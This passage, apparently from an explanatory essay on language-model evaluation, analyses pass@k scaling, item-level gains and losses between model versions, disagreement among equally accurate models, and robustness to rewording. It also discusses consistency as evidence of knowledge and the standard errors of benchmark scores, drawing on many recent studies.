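Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, using Pythia models, an older family of open models. On each problem, the chance of no correct answer fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across problems followed a power law, and the distribution of accuracies had the predicted concentration near zero. In simulations, estimating the power law's exponent from the distribution of accuracies was about ten times as accurate as fitting a line to the pass@k curve.

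A real benchmark can follow the power law only over a limited range, because it has a finite number of items. Once *k* is large enough for the model to regularly solve even the hardest solvable items, the decline becomes exponential. If some items have *p_i* exactly zero, pass@k instead levels off below 1, as in the curves Levi fitted.

The exponent affects how a user with a long list of problems should spend a limited number of attempts. One strategy is to keep trying each problem until the model solves it. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the exponent is below 1, this strategy has diminishing returns, because a few very hard problems take up most of the attempts. With an exponent of 0.35, as in Levi's fits, ten times as many attempts would solve only about 2.2 times as many problems.

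Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to move on after every failure and return to the unsolved problems later than to keep retrying the same problem. On the Beta benchmark, moving on is better because a new item has a 70% chance of success, while an item that has already failed once has a 35% chance. On the uniform benchmark, the two strategies would do equally well. Both require an automatic check of whether an answer is right.

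### When the mean is enough

The mean alone determines the expected number of mistakes, so it may be all that matters to a user who asks each question once and for whom all mistakes are equally bad. Someone who asks 1,000 different questions drawn at random from any of the three invented benchmarks should expect 300 wrong answers.

The argument assumes that the user gives every question to the model. Suppose a mistake costs $10 and answering a question without the model costs $2. On the uniform benchmark, using the model costs an average of $3 per question, so the user should answer every question without it. On the split benchmark, a user who knows which 70% of questions the model gets right can give it those and answer the rest without it, at an average cost of $0.60 per question. The model is therefore useful only on the split benchmark, even though each question comes up once and every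 mistake costs the same. The saving depends on knowing where the model fails, which the user could learn from earlier runs of the same or very similar questions.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. The paper adds that the importance of this distinction depends on supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful if a person reviews each result, as with many coding assistants, but may be unacceptable if it acts without review.

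The argument also assumes that the user's questions resemble the benchmark. If half of a user's questions were the kind the model always gets wrong on the split benchmark, the model's accuracy would drop from 70% to 50%. On the uniform benchmark, changing the mix of questions would not affect accuracy.

Finally, a model may get the same question thousands of times even if each person asks it only once. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a company's chatbot the same question. If the question comes from the uniform benchmark, about 300 of them will get a wrong answer. If it comes from the split benchmark, there is a 70% chance that none will and a 30% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number of wrong answers is 300 in both cases, but a company that could handle 300 complaints might not be able to handle 1,000.

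## Opposite changes beneath a small change in the mean

A benchmark score also hides much of what happens when a new version of a model replaces an old one. If the score rises from 70% to 72%, the new version may be slightly better on every item, or large gains on some items may have outweighed large losses on others. In general,

change in mean = (share of items that improve × average gain) − (share of items that get worse × average loss)

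Three invented updates, each tested on 100 items, all add two points:

| Update | Old accuracies | New accuracies | Items better | Items worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.70 on every item | 0.72 on every item | 100 | 0 |
| Gains only | 1 on 70 items, 0 on 30 | 1 on 72 items, 0 on 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Gains and losses | 1 on 70 items, 0 on 30 | 1 on 72 items, 0 on 28 | 12 | 10 |

The last two updates have identical histograms before and after, so an evaluator can't tell them apart even from the full distribution of accuracies. After the third update, the new version always fails ten of the 70 items that the old version always got right. The evaluator can find those ten only by comparing the two versions item by item.

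A few runs are enough to detect a large change in an item's accuracy, such as a fall from 1 to 0. Confirming a rise from 0.70 to 0.72 on a single item would take roughly 8,000 runs of each version.

### The reliable change index

Psychologists use the reliable change index to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error would explain. Cacioli applied it to two model updates, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3, treating each of the 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions as a patient and the model's accuracy on that question over ten runs as the score.

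The first step is to estimate how repeatable the scores are. Cacioli split each question's ten runs at random into two groups of five and measured the correlation between the two sets of accuracies across questions. A standard correction, 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), turns the correlation *r* between half-length measurements into the reliability of the full ten runs. The median over 1,000 random splits was 0.973 for Llama 3, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores. The remaining steps are

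measurement error of a version = (standard deviation of its accuracies) × √(1 − reliability)

error of the difference = √(old version's error² + new version's error²)

index for an item = (new accuracy − old accuracy) ÷ (error of the difference)

An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For the Llama pair, Cacioli gives an error of the difference of 0.085. A question that falls from eight correct runs to three has an index of −5.9, a reliable deterioration. A fall from eight to seven gives −1.2, which is within the margin of error.

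| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn (both together) | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Median shift among changed questions | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Accuracy didn't change reliably on most questions, largely because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Where accuracy did change, it usually changed a lot, and it fell on almost as many questions as it rose on. The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 both gained in economics and psychology, but Llama 3.1 gained in law and lost in physics, while Qwen 3 did the opposite.

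Running each version once would have missed much of this. Cacioli compared the Llama results with a single run of each version at temperature zero. Of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, 179 (42%) received the same mark in both single runs. The single runs differed on 329 questions, 83 of which (25%) had not reliably changed. Those 83 were only about 5% of all the questions that had not reliably changed, though the paper gives that share as 25%. Some of the mismatch between the single and repeated runs may come from the difference in temperature, since the repeated runs used 0.7.

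### How much of the churn could be noise

The index uses the same margin of error for every question, based on the spread of the baseline scores and the reliability of the measure (*Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*, 2025). But the noise in ten runs varies by question. It is zero if the model always gets the question right and largest if its accuracy is 0.5. When accuracy is 0.5 in both versions, the measured accuracy in two sets of ten runs will differ by at least 0.2 about half the time and by at least 0.3 about a quarter of the time. The index therefore flags many unchanged questions in the middle of the range.

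Cacioli reports two different totals for Llama. The churn of 21.3% corresponds to 426 questions, but other parts of the paper count 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, or 591 questions. The difference probably comes from the standard deviation used to calculate the minimum reliable shift. The standard deviation over all 2,000 questions gives a minimum of about 0.21, which requires a change of three correct answers out of ten. The published minimum of 0.167 requires a change of only two, and seems to be based on the 952 questions that remained after Cacioli excluded those at the same extreme in both versions.

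Noise can't explain the larger shifts. About 301 Llama questions moved by 0.4 or more. Even if all 952 remaining questions had an accuracy of 0.5 in both versions, which would produce the most noise, only about 110 would move that far by chance. For Qwen, half of the changed questions moved by at least 0.9. A shift that large would happen by chance to an unchanged question about once in 25,000 comparisons.

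Regression towards the middle is another weakness. Among Llama questions with an old accuracy of 0.2 or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those at 0.8 or more, 105 got worse and none improved. A question at 0.2 can't fall by 0.3, so this pattern would appear after almost any update. Some of the extreme old scores were also partly luck, and would have moved back towards the middle in a second set of runs even without an update. Cacioli replies that regression should affect all subjects alike, whereas Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. That is good evidence that the updates had real effects, but it doesn't show how many of the individual changes were real.

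Cacioli also tried to measure directly how many changes chance would produce, by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times and recounting. For Qwen, 95% of shuffles produced at most 299 changes in a given direction. The 306 actual improvements exceeded this limit, but the 254 deteriorations did not.

This result is weaker evidence about the losses than it seems. Tossing a fair coin to decide the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changes would give almost exactly the same limit of 299. The shuffle therefore seems to have swapped all ten runs of a question together, which keeps the size of every change and randomises only its direction. Such a test can show that gains outnumber losses, but not that either exceeds noise. Because the total was fixed at 560 and the gains exceeded 299, the losses could not. For Llama the limit was 229. The counts of 321 and 270 exceed it, but the counts behind the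 21.3% churn figure, 220 and 206, do not.

### Three GPT upgrades

Xu and Wu used a stricter method on much stronger models. They ran 900 items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name. The items were 500 questions from SuperGPQA, 100 problems from Omni-MATH hard and 300 instruction-following prompts from IFBench.

For each item, they used Fisher's exact test to compare the two versions' counts of right and wrong answers. The test holds the total number of correct runs fixed and calculates the probability that randomly dividing the 100 runs between the versions would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If one version is right in 45 of its 50 runs and the other in 30, that probability is about one in a thousand.

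With 500 items, a 5% threshold could flag up to 25 unchanged items by chance. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *n* probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × rank ÷ *n*. It flags that item and all before it, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items at or below 5%. A flagged item also had to shift by at least 0.2 to count as reliably changed. Xu and Wu called an item practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within 0.2 of zero, and inconclusive if it met neither standard.

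| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in mean | Improved | Worse | Practically equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% |
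| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both improved and worsened items. In the six where the mean rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. Raising the minimum shift to 0.25 lowers the shares of changed items, but every comparison still has changes in both directions. The nine comparisons aren't independent, because the direct upgrade from 5.4 to Sol combines the other two upgrades. On Omni-MATH hard, 23% of items changed in the first step and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between 5.4 and Sol, so some items must have changed and then changed back.

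Xu and Wu also shuffled labels, but run by run. They pooled each item's 100 results, split them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of shuffles, no item counted as changed. This supports the method, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should produce that result whenever no item has really changed. When some items have changed, it can also flag a few that haven't, so a handful of the 457 reliable changes in the table may be false.

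They drew one run at random from each version to see what a single run would have shown. The two runs had the same mark on 232 of the 457 reliably changed items, and on 18 they differed in the opposite direction from the reliable change. We should expect this when an item's accuracy doesn't change all the way from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.3, one run of each version will show the fall 56% of the time, no difference 38% of the time and an apparent improvement 6% of the time.

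Xu and Wu screened for benchmarks with many mixed items and rejected MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond for having too few, so the table's shares of changed items can't be applied to an arbitrary workload. The shares aren't necessarily too high, though, because an item that went from always wrong to always right changed but did not count as mixed.

One of the losses was almost entirely in formatting. IFBench has a strict score and a loose one that ignores certain differences in surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. The full loss would affect a program that has to parse the replies, but a person reading them might not notice it. The loose score is also a mean, so some prompts may still have got worse while others improved.

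### Why polarisation makes the changes large

If each version is either always right or always wrong on each item, an item's accuracy can only stay the same or change by 1. The more polarised a model's accuracies are, the closer its changes come to this limit. Qwen's accuracies were more polarised than Llama's, and its median shift was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for Llama.

The two-option model of sampling, in which accuracy depends on the gap between the right and wrong options' scores, shows how a modest change inside a model can have this effect. Suppose that an update lowers the gap by 2 on every item and that the temperature is 0.2:

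| Old gap | New gap | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | −4 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The update shifts all three gaps equally, but the answers change only on the item whose gap changes sign. At a temperature of 1, accuracy on that item would fall only from 0.73 to 0.27. A real update raises some gaps and lowers others, so gaps cross zero in both directions and mean accuracy may barely change.

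Items with small gaps should therefore flip first, and an experiment by Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) in *When LLMs get significantly worse* supports this. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on each MMLU-Pro question at a temperature of 0.3 and separated the questions it always got right or always got wrong from those with mixed results. They then compared the model with a copy whose parameters had been compressed to 4 bits each. The mark changed on 31% of the questions with mixed results, but on only 6% to 7% of the others.

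A new generation of a model can change which questions it fails much more than compression does. In the Qwen comparison, about 72% of the reliable changes were on questions where the old version's accuracy had been at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Consistent results from the old version on a question therefore give little assurance that accuracy on it will stay the same after a major update.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether the old model's confidence could identify which of the items it got right a new version would get wrong. Each comparison paired one such item with another that both versions got right. On MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident about the item that the new version got wrong in 74% to 84% of pairs across five updates. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was between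 44% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. One possible reason is that an error at any point can make a program fail, and the average confidence over the whole answer may not reveal that error.

### Models with equal scores that disagree

Two unrelated models with the same score can differ on individual questions, just as two versions of one model can. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared the answers of many models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16–66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16–38%.

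Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement here, so the figures overstate how often one model is right and the other wrong. They are also consistent with the models answering many of the same questions correctly. If two models each scored 70% and their successes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of questions, which is more than the highest disagreement rate among the strong models.

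Other studies confirm that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Replacing one model with another therefore changes many answers, but their agreement is not strong evidence that an answer is right.

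The differences matter to researchers who use language models to label data. Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulated drug study of 10,000 patients, in which an annotator reads medical notes and records side effects. The drug's true effect on the risk is 1.0 on the scale of their statistical model:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
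| misses side effects mainly in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| misses side effects mainly in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators give worse estimates, in opposite directions, because their errors depend on which patients received the drug.

Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. In a trial of a literacy programme, the estimated effect was 0.44 when humans marked the pupils' essays and between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models did. In a study of Russian state television, human coders had found that broadcasts linked officials with good economic news more often than with bad, but labels from two of the models gave the opposite result.

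These reanalyses don't isolate the effect of disagreement between equally accurate models, because the eight models ranged from about 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and some were probably just worse at the task. The human labels may also contain errors, particularly in the television study, where the coders were crowd workers. Still, the results show that a researcher's choice of model can change a conclusion. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends labelling with several models and reporting how well they agree. Because models share errors, researchers still need to check a sample against careful human labels.

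### What to check when replacing a model

Teams often have to replace a model because the provider shuts the old one down. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) analysed 5,139 code changes on GitHub that matched official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Of the migrations away from models that are now retired, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown date, too late to run the old model for comparison.

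The team should therefore run the old model several times on a sample of real requests while it is still available, and save the complete replies. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes one company's procedure, uses the old model as the benchmark for acceptable quality. It also warns against judging a new model with a prompt that doesn't suit it, so the team should test the new model with the existing prompt and then with an adapted one.

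In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used language models to grade how relevant passages were to search queries, and compared the grades with human ones. The effect of replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini depended on the prompt. On one of the two datasets, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a short prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt that broke the task into questions. With the short prompt, 28.0% of all grades went from right to wrong, about half of those GPT-4o Mini had got right. An update to Gemini Flash Lite raised agreement on both datasets, but 5.7% of grades still went from right to wrong.

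With results from both models, the team can count gains and losses separately and read the requests whose answers got worse. Grouping these requests by subject or type of task may reveal a pattern, such as Llama's losses in physics. The team should also weight each loss by how often the request occurs and how serious the failure is, because failing one request that thousands of customers make can matter more than improving on 20 rare ones.

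Some marks will differ between runs even if nothing has changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice at temperature zero, 1.3% of the marks differed. Compressing the model changed 8.7% of the marks but moved the mean by at most 0.05 points. Comparing two runs of the old model gives a baseline for this noise.

Kübler and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether the mean has really fallen. The test considers only the items whose marks differ between the two models. If the models are equally accurate, a loss is as likely as a gain. In one comparison, losses outnumbered gains by about 200 among roughly 2,280 changed marks. The mean had fallen by only 0.79 points, but chance would produce such an imbalance less than once in 50,000 tests. If gains and losses were equal, the test would detect no difference in accuracy however many items had changed, so the team still has to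 look at the losses themselves.

The team should also check the software around the model. If another program reads the replies, the team should score them both strictly and loosely. Kim found replacement models that rejected the old settings for temperature or reply length, and applications that hid the resulting errors. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was shut down.

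The old model can still handle risky requests while it remains available, but this is hard to do well. Sheng and Lu simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, which recovered some correct answers that the update had lost but also sacrificed some of the new version's gains. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail had a clear net benefit, of 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems.

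## Whether an always-right answer shows knowledge

Answering an item correctly in every run does not by itself show that a model knows the answer, because every run used the same prompt. People who credit a model with knowledge usually expect it to be right wherever the same fact or method is enough, even if a user rephrases the question or changes a number.

Suppose that a model has to write a Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list from index 1 to index 8, counting both ends. A common mistake is to leave out the last number, because a Python range stops just before its end point. With invented failures, the task illustrates four properties that people often run together:

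| Property | How a model can have it but lack the next one |
|---|---|
| Right once | The function is correct in the first run but leaves out index 8 in the second. |
| Right in every run of one prompt | The function is always correct with this prompt but leaves out index 8 when the prompt reads "from index 1 through index 8". |
| Right under every fair rewording | The function is correct however the user words the request, but wrong for indices 100 to 200. |
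| Right on close variants | The function is correct for every pair of indices. |

A fair rewording changes the prompt but not the question or its correct answer. A close variant is a different question, often with a different answer, that requires the same knowledge.

### One run, ten runs and ten related prompts

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, compared several of these properties on the same 541 prompts from IFEval, which contain instructions such as writing at least 400 words. A language model wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added a compatible requirement that the grader did not check, and three changed the task slightly, for example to "around 450 words".

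| Model | Right in one run | Right in ten runs of the same prompt | Right on the prompt and its nine relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

The middle column comes from ten repeated runs at a temperature of 1, while the other two columns come from single runs in which the model always took the most likely next token. The higher temperature may therefore explain some of the drop in the middle column.

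Rewording the prompts lowered scores the least. Llama was right on the original prompt and all three rewordings in 88.9% of cases, compared with 80.0% for the added requirements and 80.6% for the changed tasks. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts, and its corresponding figures were 90.4% for the rewordings, 86.5% for the added requirements and 88.7% for the changed tasks. An added requirement can make the task itself harder, so failing one of those prompts is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than failing a rewording.

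### Changing the words around a question

An average can hide large effects of wording on single questions. Switching from "please" to "I order you" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual GPQA Diamond questions by up to about 60 points in either direction. Meincke and colleagues give a test statistic for each of the 20 largest shifts, ten in each direction, which narrows the accuracies under the two wordings to two possible pairs. On the question that shifted by 61 points, GPT-4o's accuracy was either 27% with one wording and 88% with the other, or 12% and 73%.

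Only one of the 20 questions had a score of 0% or 100% with either wording. GPT-4o answered it correctly either in 75 runs with one wording and all 100 with the other, or in no runs with one and 25 with the other. The largest shifts were therefore almost all on questions with mixed results. GPT-4o had roughly 45 ceiling items with each wording, and none of them can have lost more than 28 points when the wording changed. For this pair of prompts, a correct answer in every run with one wording was a fairly good sign that GPT-4o would be right with the other.

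Irrelevant text can do more damage. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long strings of made-up words, about 10,000 tokens each, before questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different strings. The last two columns below are in percentage points, after subtracting the change that chance alone would produce:

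| Model and benchmark | Mean without extra text | Change in mean | Average change per question, in either direction | Average fall in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA Diamond | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPQA Diamond | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

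GPT-4.1's mean accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by about 20 points. Mistral's fell by 61.7 points under a stricter calculation, which picks the worst tenth using half of the runs and measures the fall using the other half. Accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value, so Mistral must have averaged at least 61.7% on these questions before the researchers added the text.

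One of GPT-5.4's failures was on the sum 22 ÷ 2 + 9. Without the extra text, it began its reply with option A (19), then calculated 20 and switched to the correct option. With the extra text, it again began with A, but added 11 and 9 to get 19 and kept the wrong option. A grader who saw only the first reply's final answer would not know that it depended on a correction partway through.

Questions with mixed results were modestly more likely to shift, but mixed results didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. A tester also couldn't find the fragile questions by using a different model, because the shifts were almost uncorrelated between models. On MMLU-Pro, step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's average change per question from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the fall in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

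*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* reports experiments that added one sentence naming a wrong option as someone else's choice. Four models switched from a correct answer to the named option 41.1% of the time when the sentence attributed the choice to a subject expert, and 12.5% of the time when it attributed the choice to "most people". Each model had answered the original question only once, so some of the correct answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses.

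Adding an expert's choice to a question gives the model evidence about the answer, so it isn't a fair rewording, and changing the answer can be reasonable. Gemma switched to the named option 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as right 20% of the time, and 58.6% when it described the source as right 90% of the time. Qwen switched in 26% to 28% of cases whatever the stated reliability, which is harder to defend as weighing the evidence.

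Translation is a more demanding form of rewording. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, asked three models the same comprehension questions in 12 languages, 40 times each. In one question, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the model has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. GPT-4o's estimated accuracy was 94% in Spanish, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. The Japanese questions don't seem harder in themselves, because native speakers scored 98% on them, the highest figure for any language.

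Whether translating a question is a fair test depends on what the tester wants to claim. A model that fails in Japanese may still be able to work out who deceived whom when asked in Spanish. The failure counts against a claim that the model can do this in every language, but not against a claim about Spanish alone.

### Changing the numbers in a question

The task of adding up even numbers comes from Turbulence, a benchmark that tests models on close variants of the same problem. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson describe it in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. It has 60 programming tasks with blanks for numbers or short strings, and filling the blanks in 100 different ways gives each task a family of variants. The researchers ran every variant five times on each of 22 models and checked the code with fixed tests and random inputs.

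The most consistent models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all at temperature zero. In the median family, they solved 98% to 99% of the variants in all five runs. So in at least half of the families, each model failed at least one variant in at least one run. Each also had 12 to 14 families with unusually low results. These models are now old, and current ones may have fewer such failures.

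Someone who tests a single variant will probably miss such gaps. If a model always solves 98 of the 100 variants and always fails the other two, a randomly chosen variant has a 98% chance of being a ceiling item. Running that item another thousand times would not reveal the two failures.

Honarvar and colleagues argue that variants in a family should be equally easy because only the values differ, and that a model capable of real reasoning would not fail on one particular pair of numbers after solving many other variants. But some values make a task harder. One of their examples asks for the list elements between index 0 and index 1, excluding both ends, so the correct result is an empty list. A model could handle ordinary ranges well and still get this wrong. That failure would show a gap in its method, but it would not show that the model solved the ordinary ranges by luck.

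Failures are harder to explain this way when the change is trivial. In a pilot experiment on word limits, Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen 3 8B fail many tasks.

### How often consistent answers are right

There is a good case for treating consistency as some evidence of knowledge. A model that guesses at random among four options has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right ten times in a row. A model that succeeds on one prompt also tends to succeed on related prompts. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten related prompts 71% of the time, compared with the 44% expected if it had an independent 92.1% chance of passing each one.

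The harder question is how much consistency reveals when nobody knows the right answer. The MMLU-Redux results of Pinhanez and colleagues, who required the same option in at least nine of ten runs, show that this depends on the model and the temperature:

| Model | Temperature | Overall accuracy | Consistent | Right when consistent | Consistently wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
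| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.0 | 43% | 11% | 94% | 1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 49% | 74% | 55% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.3 | 65% | 79% | 73% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 81% | 98% | 81% | 18% |

For the base model at a temperature of 1, consistency was strong evidence that an answer was right. The model was consistent on about 18% of the questions where its most common answer was right, but on only about 2% of those where that answer was wrong. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, consistency was weaker evidence but still useful. Its consistent answers were right 73% of the time, but when it was inconsistent, its most common answer was right only about a third of the time.

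Consistency is a weaker sign of correctness in models that repeat their answers more often, and for Llama 3.3 70B it was almost useless. The model was consistent on about 99% of the questions where its most common answer was right and about 95% of those where it was wrong. A user who trusted only its consistent answers would be right 81% of the time, the same as a user who trusted all its answers.

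A developer can increase consistency without making the model more accurate. In the Turbulence tests, setting the temperature to zero made some models solve more variants in all five runs but had little effect on accuracy. A program that answers "Yes" to everything is perfectly consistent. High-temperature runs are therefore a better test of whether a model knows an answer than low-temperature runs, though a model can still consistently choose the wrong option at high temperature.

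### When the answer is always wrong

Neither a ceiling item nor a floor item proves what a model knows. In one example from *The Illusion of Robustness*, GPT-5.4 had to pick from a list of letters the vowel with no vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z, which isn't a vowel, but correctly chose E when the question came after made-up words. The model's first answer was to a slightly different question, so teaching it about the shapes of letters would have been pointless.

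If an error persists in every run, the full replies and a few variants of the question can help to identify the cause:

| Cause | What the tester is likely to see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | the same wrong answer under different wordings, and related questions wrong in a matching way | provide a reliable source in the prompt, or correct the belief through training |
| Missing fact | varied wrong answers, or an admission of not knowing, when the question has no answer options | provide the fact or a search tool |
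| Format failure | the right content in a form that the grader rejects | change the format instruction or the grader |
| Wrong key or impossible task | a defensible answer that the key rejects, or requirements that conflict | correct or remove the item |

On a multiple-choice question, a model that lacks the relevant fact may still pick the same wrong option every time, which can look like a false belief. Asking the question without options helps to distinguish a missing fact from a false belief. If the model then gives a different answer in each run, it probably has no settled belief to correct.

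Dong and colleagues found several faulty items in IFEval. One prompt required at least four "#" characters, but the checking program could count only the letters a to z. Another required the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas without using any commas. More capable models can't solve such items, and training a model to match a wrong key would teach it the error.

### What a tester can claim

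After *K* correct runs out of *K*, a tester can say, with 95% confidence, that the model's accuracy on that prompt is at least

0.05^(1 ÷ *K*)

This gives the earlier limit of 0.74 for ten runs and a limit of 0.95 for 59. The claim covers only one version of the model, one prompt and one set of sampling settings. Increasing *K* does not extend it to other wordings or close variants.

The same formula works for *K* different prompts, each run once, if the tester draws them at random from a defined family, such as all pairs of indices up to 999. If the model gets 59 out of 59 right, its average accuracy across the family is at least 0.95, again with 95% confidence. This supports a much broader claim than repeating one prompt 59 times.

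A random sample can still miss rare failures. If a family of 100 variants contains two that the model always fails, a random sample of 10 will miss both 81% of the time, and a random sample of 50 will miss both 25% of the time. The tester should also try values likely to cause trouble, such as empty ranges and very large numbers. Those results need a separate score, because deliberately chosen cases don't represent the whole family.

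How a tester should vary a question depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a model knows a fact, the tester can reword the question, reorder or remove the answer options, ask for the fact in reverse, and set a problem that requires it. To test whether the model knows a method, the tester should change the values in the problem. If the model will work with long documents or conversation histories, some tests should include irrelevant text of the same kind and length.

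Some variants should also have a different correct answer. A model that always answers "Yes" will pass every rewording of a question whose answer is "Yes", and a model that has memorised a benchmark's solution may pass many rewordings. Changing the question so that the answer becomes "No", or a sum has a different total, reveals both problems.

A model that passes every rewording of a question but fails some close variants is still dependable on the original. That is enough for a company whose customers keep asking that question, but not for one that needs the model to apply the same rule to untested cases.

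## Error bars, number of runs and what to report

An evaluator limited to 2,000 answers from a model can ask 2,000 questions once each or 200 questions ten times each. The better choice depends on how much accuracy varies from question to question and on whether the evaluator wants to score one model, compare two, or learn which questions a model answers reliably.

### Two sources of error in a score

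A score varies by chance because the items are only a sample of the questions the evaluator could have asked, and because the model's answers vary from run to run. Let *B* be the between-item variance, which is the variance of *p_i*, and let *W* be the within-item variance, which is the average of *p_i*(1 − *p_i*). Averaging *K* runs of each item divides *W* by *K*, and averaging over *n* items divides the total by *n*. This gives the formula applied earlier to Zhang and colleagues' 50-run results:

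(standard error)² = (*B* + *W* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

If *p* is the mean accuracy, the average of *p_i*² is *p*² + *B*, so *W* = *p* − *p*² − *B*. The sum *B* + *W* is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), and the standard error for a single run doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. For 200 items with a mean of 0.7, the standard error is √(0.21 ÷ 200), or 3.2 percentage points.

With more runs, the shape starts to matter. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 200 items from each of the three invented benchmarks used earlier, on which the model has the same accuracy on every item (uniform), accuracies that follow Beta(0.7, 0.3), or only accuracies of 0 and 1 (split):

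| Benchmark | *B* | *W* | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0.21 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Beta | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
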